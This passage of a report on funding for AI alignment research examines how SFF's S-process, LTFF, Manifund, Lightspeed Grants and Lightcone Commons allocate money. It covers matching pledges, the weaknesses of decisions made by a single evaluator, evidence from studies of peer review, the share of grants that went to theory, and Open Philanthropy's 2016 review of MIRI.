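Much of that million was conditional on outside donations, through matching pledges. A matching pledge commits the funder to give a recipient a set amount, such as 0.5, 1 or 3 dollars, for each dollar raised from other donors, up to a limit. SFF introduced the pledges in 2025, and they made up just over a quarter of the money it recommended that year. The organisers wanted recipients to depend on a larger number of donors, and they wanted other donors to give more. Applicants who agreed to take some of their money this way did better in the algorithm, because it counted the outside money they would have to raise.

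PIBBSS's pledge was for $994,000. To claim all of it, the organisation would have to raise the same sum elsewhere at a matching rate of 1, about $331,000 at a rate of 3, or almost $2 million at a rate of 0.5. The remaining $20,000 equals the speculation grant it had already been awarded. Everything above the speculation grants to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and FAR AI was also a pledge. ACS Research had $400,000 that did not depend on raising money elsewhere.

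This suits organisations with staff who can raise funds better than it suits a theorist working alone. None of the 2025 awards for research led by Wentworth, David Lorell or James Payor, another independent researcher, included a pledge, and neither did the award to the Computational Rational Agents Laboratory. These recipients avoided the risk of missing a fundraising target but gave up the boost from a pledge.

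### What the process rewards

Mowshowitz's account of 2021 is the fullest description of the S-process by someone who has used it. He thought highly of his fellow recommenders and said they had tried to be honest and cooperative, but he complained that the method and the shortage of time rewarded applicants for the wrong things. He told applicants to ask for a lot of money, to make their usefulness easy to explain, and to know the right people, but not so well that a recommender had to withdraw.

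The advice to ask for a lot follows from the curves. If an applicant says it could use $1 million and a recommender draws a straight line to zero at that point, the 500,000th dollar is worth half as much as the first. If the applicant asks for $100,000, the curve reaches zero there, and even the full $100,000 is hard to justify because the last few thousand dollars look nearly worthless. If A controlled the entire $120,000 in the worked example, T would get $70,000. But if T persuaded A that it could use up to $200,000 instead of $100,000, T would get all $120,000, even though A valued T's first dollar the same as before. Recommenders can correct for this by bending the curve, and Mowshowitz says they tried, but not nearly enough.

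He also worried about the longer-term effects. A group that raises more than it needs feels pressure to spend the money so that donors will give again. It then grows beyond the size at which it works well, and small groups have little reason to stay small.

The second piece of advice was to have a standard story about impact. A group that promised papers on AI policy could win approval because recommenders recognised this as the sort of work that helps. They had doubts about people who had tried a few ambitious projects and had nothing concrete to show. This disadvantages theorists, whose work can take years to produce anything an outsider can assess. Turn-taking reduces this disadvantage, because only one recommender has to understand the work.

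Connections helped applicants. People close to the field knew that SFF existed and how to apply. Recommenders who had no time to investigate relied on what they or their friends already thought of an applicant. Groups with links to effective altruism also got the benefit of the doubt, and by Mowshowitz's count, more than half of the $9.6 million in that round went to organisations with explicit effective altruist branding. But Mowshowitz had to withdraw from the decision on Lightcone Infrastructure because he was too close to it, which he believed cost it a decent amount of money.

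In 2021, he thought there was too much money for the number of good applicants, and that any recommender given the whole budget would have handed back a substantial part. An applicant only had to convince somebody that a grant was better than nothing. By 2026, he had seen much better applicants and would gladly have directed far more money than he expected the round to have. The straight-line curve still favours large requests, regardless of how much money is available. SFF's organisers have made some effort to reach people outside the usual circles. They opened separate 2026 rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with its own recommenders, and said these were for work that might not have found support before.

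### Thirty hours for two hundred applications

Recommenders have become shorter of time. SFF asks them for about 30 hours, and in 2026 over 200 applications passed the first filter, so a recommender who considered them all would have about nine minutes for each. Mowshowitz has always spent more than 30 hours, sometimes several times more. He already knew many of the 2026 applicants and still felt short of time. He writes that nobody could keep so many applications in mind and that the process was "clearly breaking down".

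Another 2026 recommender, who goes by Zach, was harsher in *SFF is very suboptimal*. He liked the basic idea of the S-process, because several viewpoints each get their best projects funded and the donor gives up little control. But he found the software full of bugs and thought some recommenders lacked the experience for the job. For one task, recommenders had an hour to glance at 150 to 200 applications and rate their interest in each, or roughly 20 seconds apiece. He believes he read no application in full, and says recommenders often used AI summaries.

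Zach also doubted that the curves reflected recommenders' views. One recommender's curves originally implied that no applicant could make good use of more than $1.7 million, and the recommender changed them after Zach objected. Someone from the same round replied that they might be that recommender and that the curves had made more sense in context, but they endorsed the post. Zach thought matching pledges were even worse. He suspected most recommenders didn't understand the matching settings, which the organisers explained only at the end, and that several had left them at their default values.

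Despite these complaints, he guessed that SFF's grants achieve over half of what a better system could achieve with the same budget. He wrote this before the donors had made their 2026 decisions, so he was judging from earlier rounds and from how the process works.

Ethan, who runs Survival and Flourishing Corp, the company that operates the process, answered some of the criticism. He said recommenders had to skim all of the roughly 200 proposals but form opinions on only 50, and could use the software to divide up the rest. The previous round had about 120 proposals, so the workload had grown mainly through extra skimming. He said the bug that made the rating task impossible to finish had affected three proposals, and that his team had fixed it within a day of hearing about it. He conceded that the company's software wasn't always as good as it should be.

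He defended the long application form, arguing that a shorter one would attract careless applications, which would compete with careful ones for the recommenders' attention. On the five-month wait after the deadline, he pointed to speculation grants, of which speculators had approved over $8 million in April and May alone. He didn't address the complaint about matching pledges. His corrections make the process sound less chaotic than Zach described, but forming fifty opinions in 30 hours leaves only 36 minutes for each, including any meetings. Mowshowitz, who has more experience of SFF than Zach and a higher opinion of it, considered Zach's specific criticisms valid.

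### Regranting and Lightspeed Grants

Regranting on Manifund has no meetings or curves, because each regrantor spends a budget alone. If A and B were regrantors with $60,000 each and the opinions in the worked example, A would fund T and B would fund E, as in the S-process. They could do this in days, without waiting for a deadline. But B would have no meeting in which to tell A about a flaw in T. Neither would know for certain what the other was about to fund, so a project might get nothing because each left it for the other to fund.

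SFF's speculators are similar to regrantors, except that recommenders later review most of the projects the speculators chose. A small project therefore gets money quickly and usually a second review. The speculators also have a lot of influence over the full round, because an applicant they all reject rarely reaches it.

Lightspeed Grants, Habryka's 2023 programme, tried to speed up the joint decision. It used software developed for the S-process and aimed to give answers within 60 days. Habryka wrote that the programme selected its evaluators for their reasoning ability and for their "networks including applicants/references". An evaluator who already knows an applicant, or knows someone who does, can decide faster, so the programme sought the personal connections that Mowshowitz had worried about.

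The programme received about 600 requests for roughly $150 million in total, or $350 million if every applicant got the maximum they asked for. Habryka identified $15–20 million of grants that he would have made by the standards he had used at SFF and LTFF, and guessed that he could find another $5–10 million with more time. The programme distributed $9.62 million, about 6 per cent of the basic $150 million, so many applicants who deserved a grant by his standards received nothing.

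### How Lightcone Commons changes the S-process

Lightcone Commons keeps SFF's curves and competing judges but drops much of the rest of its process. According to Lightcone Commons' *Apply*, the form asks what applicants are working on, what they would do with the money and who is involved, plus some logistical details. Applicants can edit their answers after submitting them. They don't need a speculation grant to be considered, and evaluators can recommend people who never applied. Habryka plans a round every three months, whereas SFF runs its Main Round once a year. He allowed two months for decisions in the first round, which closed to applications in late August.

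Evaluators don't have to read every application or attend meetings. Mowshowitz, one of the evaluators, plans to skip anything outside his main interests by default. This deals with the overload he complained about at SFF, but it could also mean that only one or two evaluators read a mathematical proposal. If they dislike it, nobody else will have formed a view.

Donors can choose projects themselves, defer to the platform's evaluators, or bring their own evaluator, which gives them more choices than Tallinn had when he was SFF's only funder. Habryka estimates that a donor who brings a trusted evaluator could decide in two or three hours. He recommends about 10 hours for donors who need to get to know the evaluators and about 50 for those who want to choose projects themselves. Donors see the applications and most of the evaluations before they commit any money. Once they lock in their decisions,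 they have two months to pay, and Habryka will bar anyone who doesn't from later rounds. As at SFF, no participant can veto another's grant.

When several donors want to fund the same project, Lightcone Commons has them share its cost in proportion to what each is giving in the round. If one donor is giving $3 million and another $1 million, and both want a project to receive $100,000, they pay $75,000 and $25,000 respectively. If the second donor wants the project to receive $150,000, that donor pays the last $50,000 alone. The same rule applies to evaluators.

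Cost-sharing prevents the last donor to decide from leaving the others to pay, but it can take money from unusual projects. If A and B from the worked example have $90,000 each and take turns, A puts nearly everything into T because B is already paying for E. T receives $80,000 and E receives $100,000. If the software applies cost-sharing exactly as Habryka describes, A must pay half of the part of E that both of them want, so T receives only about $69,000 and E about $111,000. A could avoid this by pretending not to value E. Mowshowitz thinks people can game the system a little, but only in ways that the other participants would notice.

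Habryka also dropped SFF's special treatment of matching pledges. Applicants can still request a matching pledge, but evaluators weigh it like any other fact about the proposal. He plans no separate tracks, though donors can promote their own topics. An early example is Lightcone Commons' *Apply via the Epistemics Fund*, where applicants can apply to a fund sponsored by the research non-profit Ought. Their proposals also enter the standard round.

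The platform includes regranting for urgent projects, with donors giving "direct grantors" a budget they can spend immediately. If a direct grantor gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it at least that much, the first $10,000 of the award refills the grantor's budget. Grantors will therefore run out of money unless later rounds also fund the projects they choose or a donor tops up their budget. Habryka hopes that most successful applicants will eventually get at least part of their money within a week or two this way, but direct grants were limited in the first round.

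Evaluators receive 2 per cent of the money they direct, or $20,000 on every $1 million, and the platform receives 3 per cent, or $30,000. The evaluators' fee rewards them for winning donors' confidence, but they earn nothing for advising a donor to wait. The fee gives them no reason to favour one applicant over another, because they earn the same whichever project gets the money.

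## Arguments and experiments on small grants made by individual judgement

At both the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF), one person's opinion has often decided whether a project gets money. People who favour this approach argue that the best projects are worth far more than the rest, and that a funder who waits for agreement will miss them. Sceptics reply that when only one evaluator supports a project, the others usually have good reason not to.

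### Why a funder might accept many failures

Karnofsky, who co-founded Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), compared two $1 million grants in *Hits-Based Giving* (2016). One was certain to prevent 500 deaths, while the other had a 10 per cent chance of preventing 5,000 and would otherwise achieve nothing. He considered them equally good because each would prevent 500 deaths on average. He was willing to fund work that was more than 90 per cent likely to fail if success would be valuable enough.

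As evidence, he cited the Rockefeller Foundation, which paid for the agricultural research behind the Green Revolution. That research greatly increased harvests in poor countries and may have saved a billion people from starvation. He also cited Katharine McCormick, a rich American feminist who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill when nobody else would. A donor who had backed one of these projects and many failures would still have done very well.

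Karnofsky concluded that few people should be involved in each decision, because he thought a compromise between many people would probably be reasonable but was unlikely to be extraordinary. Ideally, a trusted specialist would be very excited about a grantee whose approach few others appreciated. He also opposed strict conflict-of-interest rules. He lived with friends who shared his interest in effective altruism, and a ban on their advice would have excluded some of the opinions he valued most.

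Karnofsky required the specialist to know the objections to a grant and answer questions about them, and he and Cari Tuna had to sign off on every recommendation. He thought the approach suited major donors, who have time to examine a case, better than individuals who would have to take his team's word for it. LTFF applied much the same approach to money that came partly from small donors.

Coefficient Giving has since published a more cautious version of the essay, *Hits-Based Giving*. In it, the staff say they suspect their estimates are more often too high than too low, which gives them a practical reason to prefer safer grants. They look for people with strong track records and try to fund only grantees with clear goals and outputs that an outsider can recognise. If they don't know what success would look like, they don't fund the project. Adam Shimi's plan to define goal-directedness,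 which LTFF funded, might well have failed that test.

Coefficient Giving lists among its successes its support, from 2017, for David Baker's work on designing proteins with machine learning, a method that was then unproven. Baker shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2024. But he already led his field and had a university laboratory when the grants began, so his case supports taking risks on ideas more than on unknown people. Coefficient Giving's staff also list disappointments, such as malaria research that has not yet saved any lives. It is impossible to tell from a few famous successes how many failures went with each.

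*Some things I noticed while LARPing as a grantmaker* (Stein-Perlman, 2026) applies the same idea to how a grant-maker should spend time. If a funder's ordinary grants are worth $1 for every dollar spent, finding a $1 million project worth ten times as much gains $9 million, while correctly approving a $1 million project worth 1.5 times as much gains only $500,000. Careful ranking of ordinary applications therefore matters much less than finding exceptional ones. Stein-Perlman adds that many of his points come from reasoning rather than experience.

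### A first grant as a test

EA Funds expects most of the Transformative AI Fund's grants to achieve little or nothing, and a few great successes to make up for them. It argues that a first grant of $25,000 often decides whether a pilot project happens, and that many large funders don't make grants that small. People who can't get money in time may take a safer option, such as a doctorate or a secure job. The fund also accepts applications from anyone, hoping to find projects its staff would never have thought to ask for.

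A small first grant also lets a funder see how somebody works before committing more money. Suppose 100 newcomers apply, ten of them would do valuable research, and a year's stipend is $80,000. Funding them all for the year would cost $8 million, or $800,000 for each valuable researcher. The funder could instead pay everyone for three months, for $2 million, and then choose whom to keep. If it recognises eight of the ten good researchers and wrongly keeps 18 of the others, the remaining nine months cost another $1.56 million. In total, it spends about $445,000 for each valuable researcher it keeps.

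But this only works if three months' work helps the funder tell which researchers are good. If it doesn't, and the funder keeps 26 people at random, an average of 2.6 of them will be good, at about $1.4 million each, which is worse than paying everyone for the full year. Someone who runs experiments can often show working code or a result after three months, but a theorist may only have notes and an unfinished proof, which look much the same whether or not the proof will succeed.

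LTFF considered the results of applicants' earlier grants when deciding whether to fund them again. Zhang (2023), in *Select examples of adverse selection in longtermist grantmaking*, lists disguised cases of rejected applications, most of them from LTFF. Perhaps the most common reason for rejection is that an earlier research grant had produced mediocre results. Another applicant had produced no results from an earlier grant and hadn't explained why. The managers counted a negative result as a result, so a theorist who could show that an idea had failed was better off than one who submitted nothing.

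### When the most enthusiastic evaluator decides

If one supporter is enough to fund a grant, the most optimistic evaluator decides, and that person may just have overestimated it the most. This is a form of the winner's curse, named for auctions, where the bidder who most overestimates an object's value tends to win and overpay.

Suppose six evaluators assess a project whose true value is 0, and their errors are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The average estimate will usually be close to 0, but the highest will be about 1.27 on average. If the bar for funding is 1, there is a 65 per cent chance that at least one evaluator will rate the project above it, but less than a 1 per cent chance that the group's average will exceed it.

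One remedy is to require more enthusiasm from a single supporter than from a whole group. In the table, each rule has a threshold that only 1 in 100 worthless projects passes. The table compares two kinds of good project. The first has a value of 2, which all six evaluators can recognise, with the usual error. The second has a value of 4, but only one evaluator knows enough to recognise it, and the other five judge the project as if it were worthless.

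| Rule | Bar | Chance of funding a project worth 2 that all six can assess | Chance of funding a project worth 4 that only one can assess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of six estimates | 0.95 | Over 99% | 24% |
| Highest of six estimates | 2.93 | 69% | 86% |

Averaging evaluators' scores works better than relying on one supporter when everyone can assess the project, but worse when only that supporter understands it. Conceptual research is often the second case, because few evaluators can follow it. But a funder can't tell from the scores which case applies, because an evaluator with rare knowledge and one who is badly mistaken may give the same high score.

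SFF has some protection against its most mistaken recommender. Recommenders have limited budgets, so funding a bad project leaves them less for others they favour. The donor also makes the final decision, which Habryka called one of the system's main strengths in a conversation with Austin Chen recorded before Lightcone Commons opened. A donor who had meant to give $2 million can examine the recommenders' reasoning, find it poor, and give $200,000 or nothing. This check is less useful for mathematical proposals, where a donor may be unable to tell good reasoning from bad.

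Habryka also said he didn't believe that grant-making benefits from specialists, because people who do it full-time lose their experience of the work they are judging. He thought the more successful grant-makers at Coefficient Giving had also done research and published their ideas. This is an argument for choosing evaluators who are active in the field, as LTFF did and Lightcone Commons does. EA Funds has taken the opposite view with its new full-time team.

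Having several funders also protects against mistakes, since a good project that one funder misses may find support elsewhere. If each of three funders has a 60 per cent chance of missing a good project, and their errors are independent, the chance that all three miss it is about 22 per cent. But bad projects also become more likely to find funding. If each funder has a 10 per cent chance of wrongly accepting a bad project, the chance that at least one accepts it is about 27 per cent, again assuming independent errors.

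Both effects are weaker when the funders rely on the same people, as these programmes often do. Zhang accepts that funders who coordinate closely may make the same errors, and that a network of independent funders is less likely to overlook a strange but excellent project.

The value of giving every project more chances at funding depends on how much harm the worst projects do. In a reply to Zhang's post, a member of Manifund's team imagined 100 projects, of which one is worth 1,000, four do harm worth 100 each, and the rest achieve nothing. Funding all of them gains 600. But if two are worth 1,000 each and three do harm worth 1,000 each, funding everything loses 1,000, so careful selection matters much more. The writer guessed that the first case was closer to the truth. His example was the prediction-market site Manifold, which two other funders had rejected before the small-grants programme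 ACX Grants funded it.

Another commenter objected that a start-up investor can lose only the money invested, whereas a grant can do wider damage. For example, a grant might support someone who argues for AI safety combatively and unconvincingly, or who is careless with dangerous information. This worry applies less to most theoretical research. A failed attempt to prove something about off switches mainly wastes money and the researcher's time, so a funder can accept more failures there than in public outreach.

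### Projects that other funders have turned down

Small funders also face adverse selection. Better-informed funders have already funded many of the good projects, so those still looking for money are worse than average. Stein-Perlman describes this as another form of the winner's curse. A grant changes whether a project happens only if no other funder would have paid for it, and the others may have refused because they knew of a problem with it. Karnofsky similarly wrote in 2016 that he was reluctant to fund projects that suited another funder, because he would either be paying slightly sooner than that funder or backing something it had declined for good reason.

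Suppose half of all projects are good, and an established funder accepts 70 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. Of 100 projects, it will decline 15 good ones and 45 bad ones, so only a quarter of the projects it declines are good. A new funder who doesn't know about the earlier decisions may still think half of them are good.

Zhang's cases show what such a funder can miss. One academic proposed a seemingly new line of safety research in a subject that none of LTFF's managers knew. Zhang eventually found a respected scientist in a neighbouring field, who said that such work was common in that subfield. Another applicant had endorsements and used the right vocabulary, but Zhang and the other managers couldn't see how the work differed from research that simply makes AI systems more capable. In other cases, a manager had heard rumours about an applicant, and Zhang then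 found serious problems of character or integrity, such as credible evidence of plagiarism or faked data.

Some donors told an LTFF manager that they had funded projects because they were confident LTFF would fund them anyway, but more slowly. The manager checked and found that LTFF had already rejected several of those projects.

One of Zhang's cases, however, turned out to be a false alarm. Zhang had minor concerns about an applicant and began to investigate, but another funder funded the project first, apparently without making the same checks. As far as Zhang could later establish, none of the concerns were justified, so caution would only have delayed or prevented a reasonable grant.

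LTFF didn't explain its rejections publicly because some of the information was private, explanations took time, and public criticism could humiliate applicants or discourage others from applying. Zhang also feared that other funders would follow LTFF's highly subjective choices too closely.

The list can't show how common adverse selection is. Zhang chose the cases partly because they illustrate risks, and changed or merged some of them to protect the people involved. LTFF and other funders turned down most projects simply because the likely benefit didn't justify the cost. A new funder can't tell whether an unfunded project has a hidden problem, whether others rejected it for poor reasons, or whether nobody has looked at it. The last is more likely with a newcomer asking for a small first grant than with an organisation that has been raising money for years.

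Stein-Perlman recommends asking the other funders, although he notes that they may be unable to share everything they know. Lightcone Commons makes this easier by showing donors the same applications and most of the evaluations. But funders who always consult each other will end up with similar opinions, so an unusual project no longer gets several independent judgements. A funder could limit this by asking others for facts, such as whether an applicant finished the last project, and ignoring their overall verdict.

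### Studies of grant-making in other sciences

Researchers have studied grant-making in biology, medicine and other sciences, which have many more grants and results that are easier to count. Even there, the evidence that careful review leads to better research is limited. *Individual versus general structured feedback to improve agreement in grant peer review*, which reports a randomised trial with grant reviewers, cites a systematic review that found little evidence on the effects of grant peer review.

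*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared two ways of funding life scientists in the United States. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses people, gives them freedom to experiment, tolerates early failure and rewards long-term success. The National Institutes of Health (NIH) mostly funds defined projects, with shorter review cycles and less tolerance of failure. The economists couldn't assign scientists at random, so they compared the institute's investigators with similarly accomplished NIH-funded scientists, before and after the investigators were appointed. The investigators produced highly cited papers at a much higher rate, and their research moved in new directions.

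This supports Evan Hubinger's idea of tenure for good independent researchers. It is much weaker support for giving $40,000 to a recent graduate, because the institute's investigators were already accomplished and had laboratories and colleagues. A six-month LTFF stipend went to a person, but the need to show results before the next application made it more like an NIH grant. A funder who uses short grants as tests gives up some of the patience that may have helped the institute's investigators.

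The studies of reviewers apply more directly. *Why do reviewers disagree?* (Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues, 2026) analysed 134,991 reviews of 28,573 applications to four Norwegian funders between 2013 and 2024. It measured reliability, the share of the variation in scores that reflects differences between applications rather than who reviewed them or other circumstances. The four funders' averages ranged from 0.50 to 0.65, below the 0.75 that researchers commonly treat as good.

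Single reviewers are less reliable. Earlier studies summarised by Hesselberg and colleagues found that the reliability of one reviewer's score was between 0.17 and 0.37 at the US National Science Foundation and 0.26 at the Austrian Science Fund. At those levels, a funder would need between 6 and 15 reviewers per application to reach a reliability of 0.75. If LTFF's managers were only as reliable as the Austrian reviewers, about three quarters of the variation in a lone manager's scores came from something other than differences between the applications.

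Choosing different reviewers would probably not reduce disagreement much. Hesselberg and colleagues attributed only 3.1 per cent of the variation in disagreement to the stable habits of individual reviewers. They also found that reviewers picked for their specialist knowledge disagreed slightly more than general panel members, though they had expected the opposite. They suggest clearer criteria and more structured reviews, but expect only small improvements from them.

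This probably carries over to alignment research, where funders have fewer shared standards than in an established science. Low agreement doesn't settle whether a funder should average opinions or follow one enthusiastic reviewer, because a reviewer who disagrees may be mistaken or may know something the others don't. Reviewers also sometimes agree. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions under EU's Seventh Framework Programme* describes a European scheme in which groups of about three experts agreed closely, even before they met to discuss a proposal. This may be partly because the scheme was very competitive and attracted high-quality applications. A fund that accepts first attempts from anyone will receive more varied applications.

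Reviewers seem to agree more often about weak applications than strong ones. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding Applications*, pairs of reviewers judged whether proposals cleared a hypothetical bar. They agreed on 81–82 per cent of the poorer applications, but only 33–35 per cent of the top-scoring ones. Greater expertise made no difference. Two people who each approve few applications will agree more often on rejections, which explains part of the gap. Still, the finding is awkward for hits-based giving, which depends on recognising exceptional projects and gains little from rejecting hopeless ones.

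A more direct test of relying on an enthusiast is whether proposals that divide reviewers turn out better. *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?* covers 227 biomedical projects funded from a pool of 2,063 applications, typically with ten reviewers each. Projects with better average scores received more citations, but those that had divided reviewers did no better than others with similar averages. This favours LTFF's averaging over SFF's reliance on individuals. But all 227 had won funding on their average scores, so the study leaves out projects that one reviewer loved and the rest rejected, which matter most here. Citations are also a poor measure of alignment theory, much of which appears as forum posts.

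Fortin and Currie (2013), in *Big Science vs. Little Science*, compared the size of researchers' grants with their article and citation counts over four years. The researchers worked at universities in three disciplines and had grants from Canada's main funder of natural science. Researchers with larger grants had somewhat more impact, but the relationship was weak, and impact per dollar fell as grants grew. Those who also had money from the national health research funder were no more productive than those who didn't.

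Many small grants may therefore produce more than a few large ones when the recipients already have salaries. An independent researcher's grant also has to cover rent and food, so halving it may force that person to take another job, whereas a professor whose grant is halved may hire one fewer assistant. The Canadian results are therefore some reason to doubt that a theory group with $1 million will achieve ten times as much as one with $100,000, but they don't justify making stipends too small to live on.

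*Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) sets out the case for concentrating money. A few scientists produce a large share of important work, and past performance is a good guide to who they will be, though newcomers have none to judge. Some fields also need telescopes or other facilities that no small grant could buy, but theorists don't. Small groups may also lack enough colleagues to develop ideas together, which is a more serious problem for someone working alone on alignment theory.

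## What the grant records show about theory and about larger funders

The grant records don't support the common claim in AI safety that the small funders specialised in theory. Another common claim, that larger funders overlooked theory, is only partly true.

### Theory in the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round

The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) recommended $34.33 million in 2025. Its list gives the purpose of nearly every award as "general support", so any count of theory grants depends on what each recipient is known for. The table shows the clearest cases first, then groups that combine theory with other work.

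| Recipient | Award | Of which matching pledge |
|---|---|---|
| Eisenstat Research Program | $593,000 | None |
| Research led by John Wentworth | $258,000 | None |
| Agent Foundations Field Network (two awards) | $244,000 | None |
| Research led by David Lorell | $230,000 | None |
| Research led by James Payor | $202,000 | None |
| Computational Rational Agents Laboratory (CORAL) | $140,000 | None |
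| Live Theory | $128,000 | $70,000 |
| Mathematical Metaphysics Institute | $85,000 | None |
| Narrow count: 5.5% of the round | $1,880,000 | $70,000 |
| Timaeus | $276,000 | $206,000 |
| Topos Institute | $220,000 | $20,000 |
| With these two: 6.9% | $2,376,000 | $296,000 |
| PIBBSS | $1,014,000 | $994,000 |
| ACS Research | $706,000 | $306,000 |
| Wide count: 11.9% | $4,096,000 | $1,596,000 |

Most of the recipients in the narrow count are easy to classify. Wentworth and Lorell study how minds form abstractions, Payor is best known for a theorem in the logic of provability, and CORAL is Vanessa Kosoy's group. Three awards are harder to classify. One award to the Agent Foundations Field Network, of $79,000, is for "algorithm design", which may be more practical. Live Theory is closer to philosophy than to mathematics, and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute is in the table mainly because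 of its name. Without those three, theory's share falls to 4.6 per cent.

The wide count includes groups whose work is only partly theoretical or only partly about alignment. Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics, to study how neural networks develop during training, but also runs many experiments. The Topos Institute works on category theory and its applications, much of which has no direct link to alignment. PIBBSS fellows work on many subjects, and ACS Research does experiments as well as conceptual research.

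The table leaves out the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which received $1.6 million, because by 2025 it had largely moved from theory to public communication and policy. Including it would raise the wide count to 16.6 per cent. About $5 million of the round went to causes other than AI, so theory's share of the AI money was a little higher than its share of the whole round. Without MIRI, it was 6.5 per cent on the narrow count and 14 per cent on the wide one.

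Matching pledges, which were conditional on recipients raising outside money, made up 39 per cent of the wide count and 4 per cent of the narrow count. PIBBSS had chosen a matching rate of 1, so it had to raise the full $994,000 by the end of June 2026. ACS Research needed $204,000 at its rate of 1.5, and Timaeus needed about $275,000 at 0.75. If nobody in the round had raised any outside money, the recipients in the narrow count would have had about 7 per cent of what remained, and those in the wide count about 10 per cent.

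Policy and advocacy groups received considerably more than theory did. The AI Futures Project received more than all eight recipients in the narrow count combined, and the AI Policy Institute received almost as much as those eight, at $1.64 million. RAND's Technology and Security Policy Center received $1.02 million, the Foundation for American Innovation $777,000, the Center for AI Safety Action Fund $772,000 and the Centre for the Governance of AI $756,000. The AI Policy Institute and these four together received $4.96 million, more than the wide count of theory.

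SFF puts an asterisk beside an award if a recommender wants to disown it publicly, and none of the theory awards has one. Theory's small share therefore probably reflects how many theorists applied, how much money they could use, and recommenders' other priorities more than open opposition to theory.

Theory's share was even smaller in 2024. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists $19.01 million of recommendations. The Alignment Research Center, whose research is mostly mathematical, got $197,000, the Eisenstat programme $103,000 and the Mathematical Metaphysics Institute $53,000. Together they received 1.9 per cent of the total. Adding Timaeus, the Topos Institute and Simplex, which applies a mathematical theory of prediction to neural networks, brings the share to 5.2 per cent. Theory received more in 2025 partly because the Eisenstat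 award grew by $490,000, and partly because Wentworth, Lorell, Payor and others joined the list.

### Theory among the Long-Term Future Fund's grants

Readers can filter EA Funds' *Grants Database* by fund, date, grantee and size, but not by kind of research. The payout reports of the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) describe most grants in one line, which is usually enough to tell theory from experiments.

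Bergal and colleagues list about 260 grants worth $10.0 million for January 2022 to April 2023. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues report $2.08 million for 34 grantees in the second half of 2021 in *Long-Term Future Fund*. In the table below, a grant counts as theory only if its description names mathematical or conceptual work on alignment, such as a doctorate on embedded agency, the study of reasoners that are part of the world they reason about. The experiments category includes work on models and learning algorithms, but not software that helps researchers do their jobs.

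| Period | All listed grants | Theory | Experiments | Theory's share of all money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second half of 2021 | $2.08 million | $62,000 | $373,000 | 3% |
| 2022 | $7.57 million | $588,000 | $766,000 | 8% |
| January to April 2023 | $2.46 million | $320,000 | $583,000 | 13% |

These counts are approximate and probably too low in both columns, because many grants are described only as "AI alignment research". Including grants that mix theory with other work, or that may involve theory, would add ten grants for January 2022 to April 2023, among them $280,000 for PIBBSS and $220,000 for Alexander Turner, who planned to combine theory with the study of model internals. This would raise theory's share for those sixteen months from 9 per cent to about 17 per cent.

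Theory did better when compared only with experiments. From January 2022 to April 2023, theory received $908,000 and experiments received $1.35 million, so theory got about 40 per cent of the money that clearly went to one or the other. This is the best evidence in the records for LTFF's reputation as a funder of theory. But more than three quarters of the listed money went to neither, and much of that paid for courses, career changes, conferences, AI policy and work on pandemics.

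All 22 theory grants in those sixteen months went to individuals or pairs, and the median was about $26,000, compared with $165,000 for SFF's nine theory awards in 2025. A few people received much of LTFF's theory money. Wentworth's $180,000 grant was almost a third of the theory total for 2022, and Kosoy's $100,000 grant was almost a third of the total for early 2023.

Organisations, training programmes and events received between a quarter and a third of the listed money. The four largest grants went to the Centre for the Governance of AI, the mentoring programme SERI MATS, an anonymous applicant's conference, and the trial of a London organisation meant to produce more safety researchers. They totalled $1.2 million, more than all the theory grants combined. LTFF described the $316,000 for SERI MATS as a way to increase the number of "alignment theorists", and Wentworth was one of the programme's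 mentors. If the whole SERI MATS grant counted as theory, theory's share of the money over the sixteen months would be 12 per cent.

### How Open Philanthropy judged alignment theory

In 2016, Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) considered a large grant to MIRI. MIRI then worked mainly on agent foundations, outside mainstream academia, and few people were clearly qualified to assess its research. Open Philanthropy therefore organised a much more thorough review than any described in LTFF's published rationales.

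MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered especially good. Four were about logical uncertainty, the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that would take too long to prove or disprove. The fifth was about how a computer system could reason reliably about systems like itself.

Two of Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Paul Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) read each of the four written papers. Seven computer science professors and a graduate student wrote outside reviews. Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda. Everyone except the outside reviewers then met for a day to discuss it.

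The reviewers generally found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. They made an exception for Fallenstein and Kumar's paper on self-reference, which one reviewer thought relatively few computer scientists could have written. The advisers compared the body of work to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. One of the papers, an unfinished draft by Kosoy, received very mixed reviews, and LTFF gave her $100,000 four years later.

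Most of the advisers also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial for safety, and some who thought it could help expected progress to be difficult. The advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to be useful if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. Deep learning has driven AI's progress since 2016, so this objection is stronger now.

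MIRI had predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed unless they had far more time to discuss the work, whether or not it had made substantial progress. They were unimpressed, but they would also have been if the work was weak, so their reaction is little evidence of who was right. Christiano, who had thought about the subject longest, tended to be the most optimistic of the advisers, and Open Philanthropy allowed that he might understand the problem better than the others. LTFF had a similar difficulty with Kosoy.

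Because of these doubts, Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000, about a quarter of MIRI's annual budget. It decided against a larger grant of $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have paid for four to six more researchers. It admitted that its assessment might be wrong, and that a mistake could be harmful because MIRI was unlikely to get much money from traditional sources. It also credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem early and drawing other people into the field. Part of the grant compensated MIRI for the time its senior staff had spent on the review.

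MIRI (2016) said the money was its largest grant so far and its second-largest single contribution. So a funder with strong reservations about the theory had given MIRI more than any previous institutional funder had.

### The larger grants that followed

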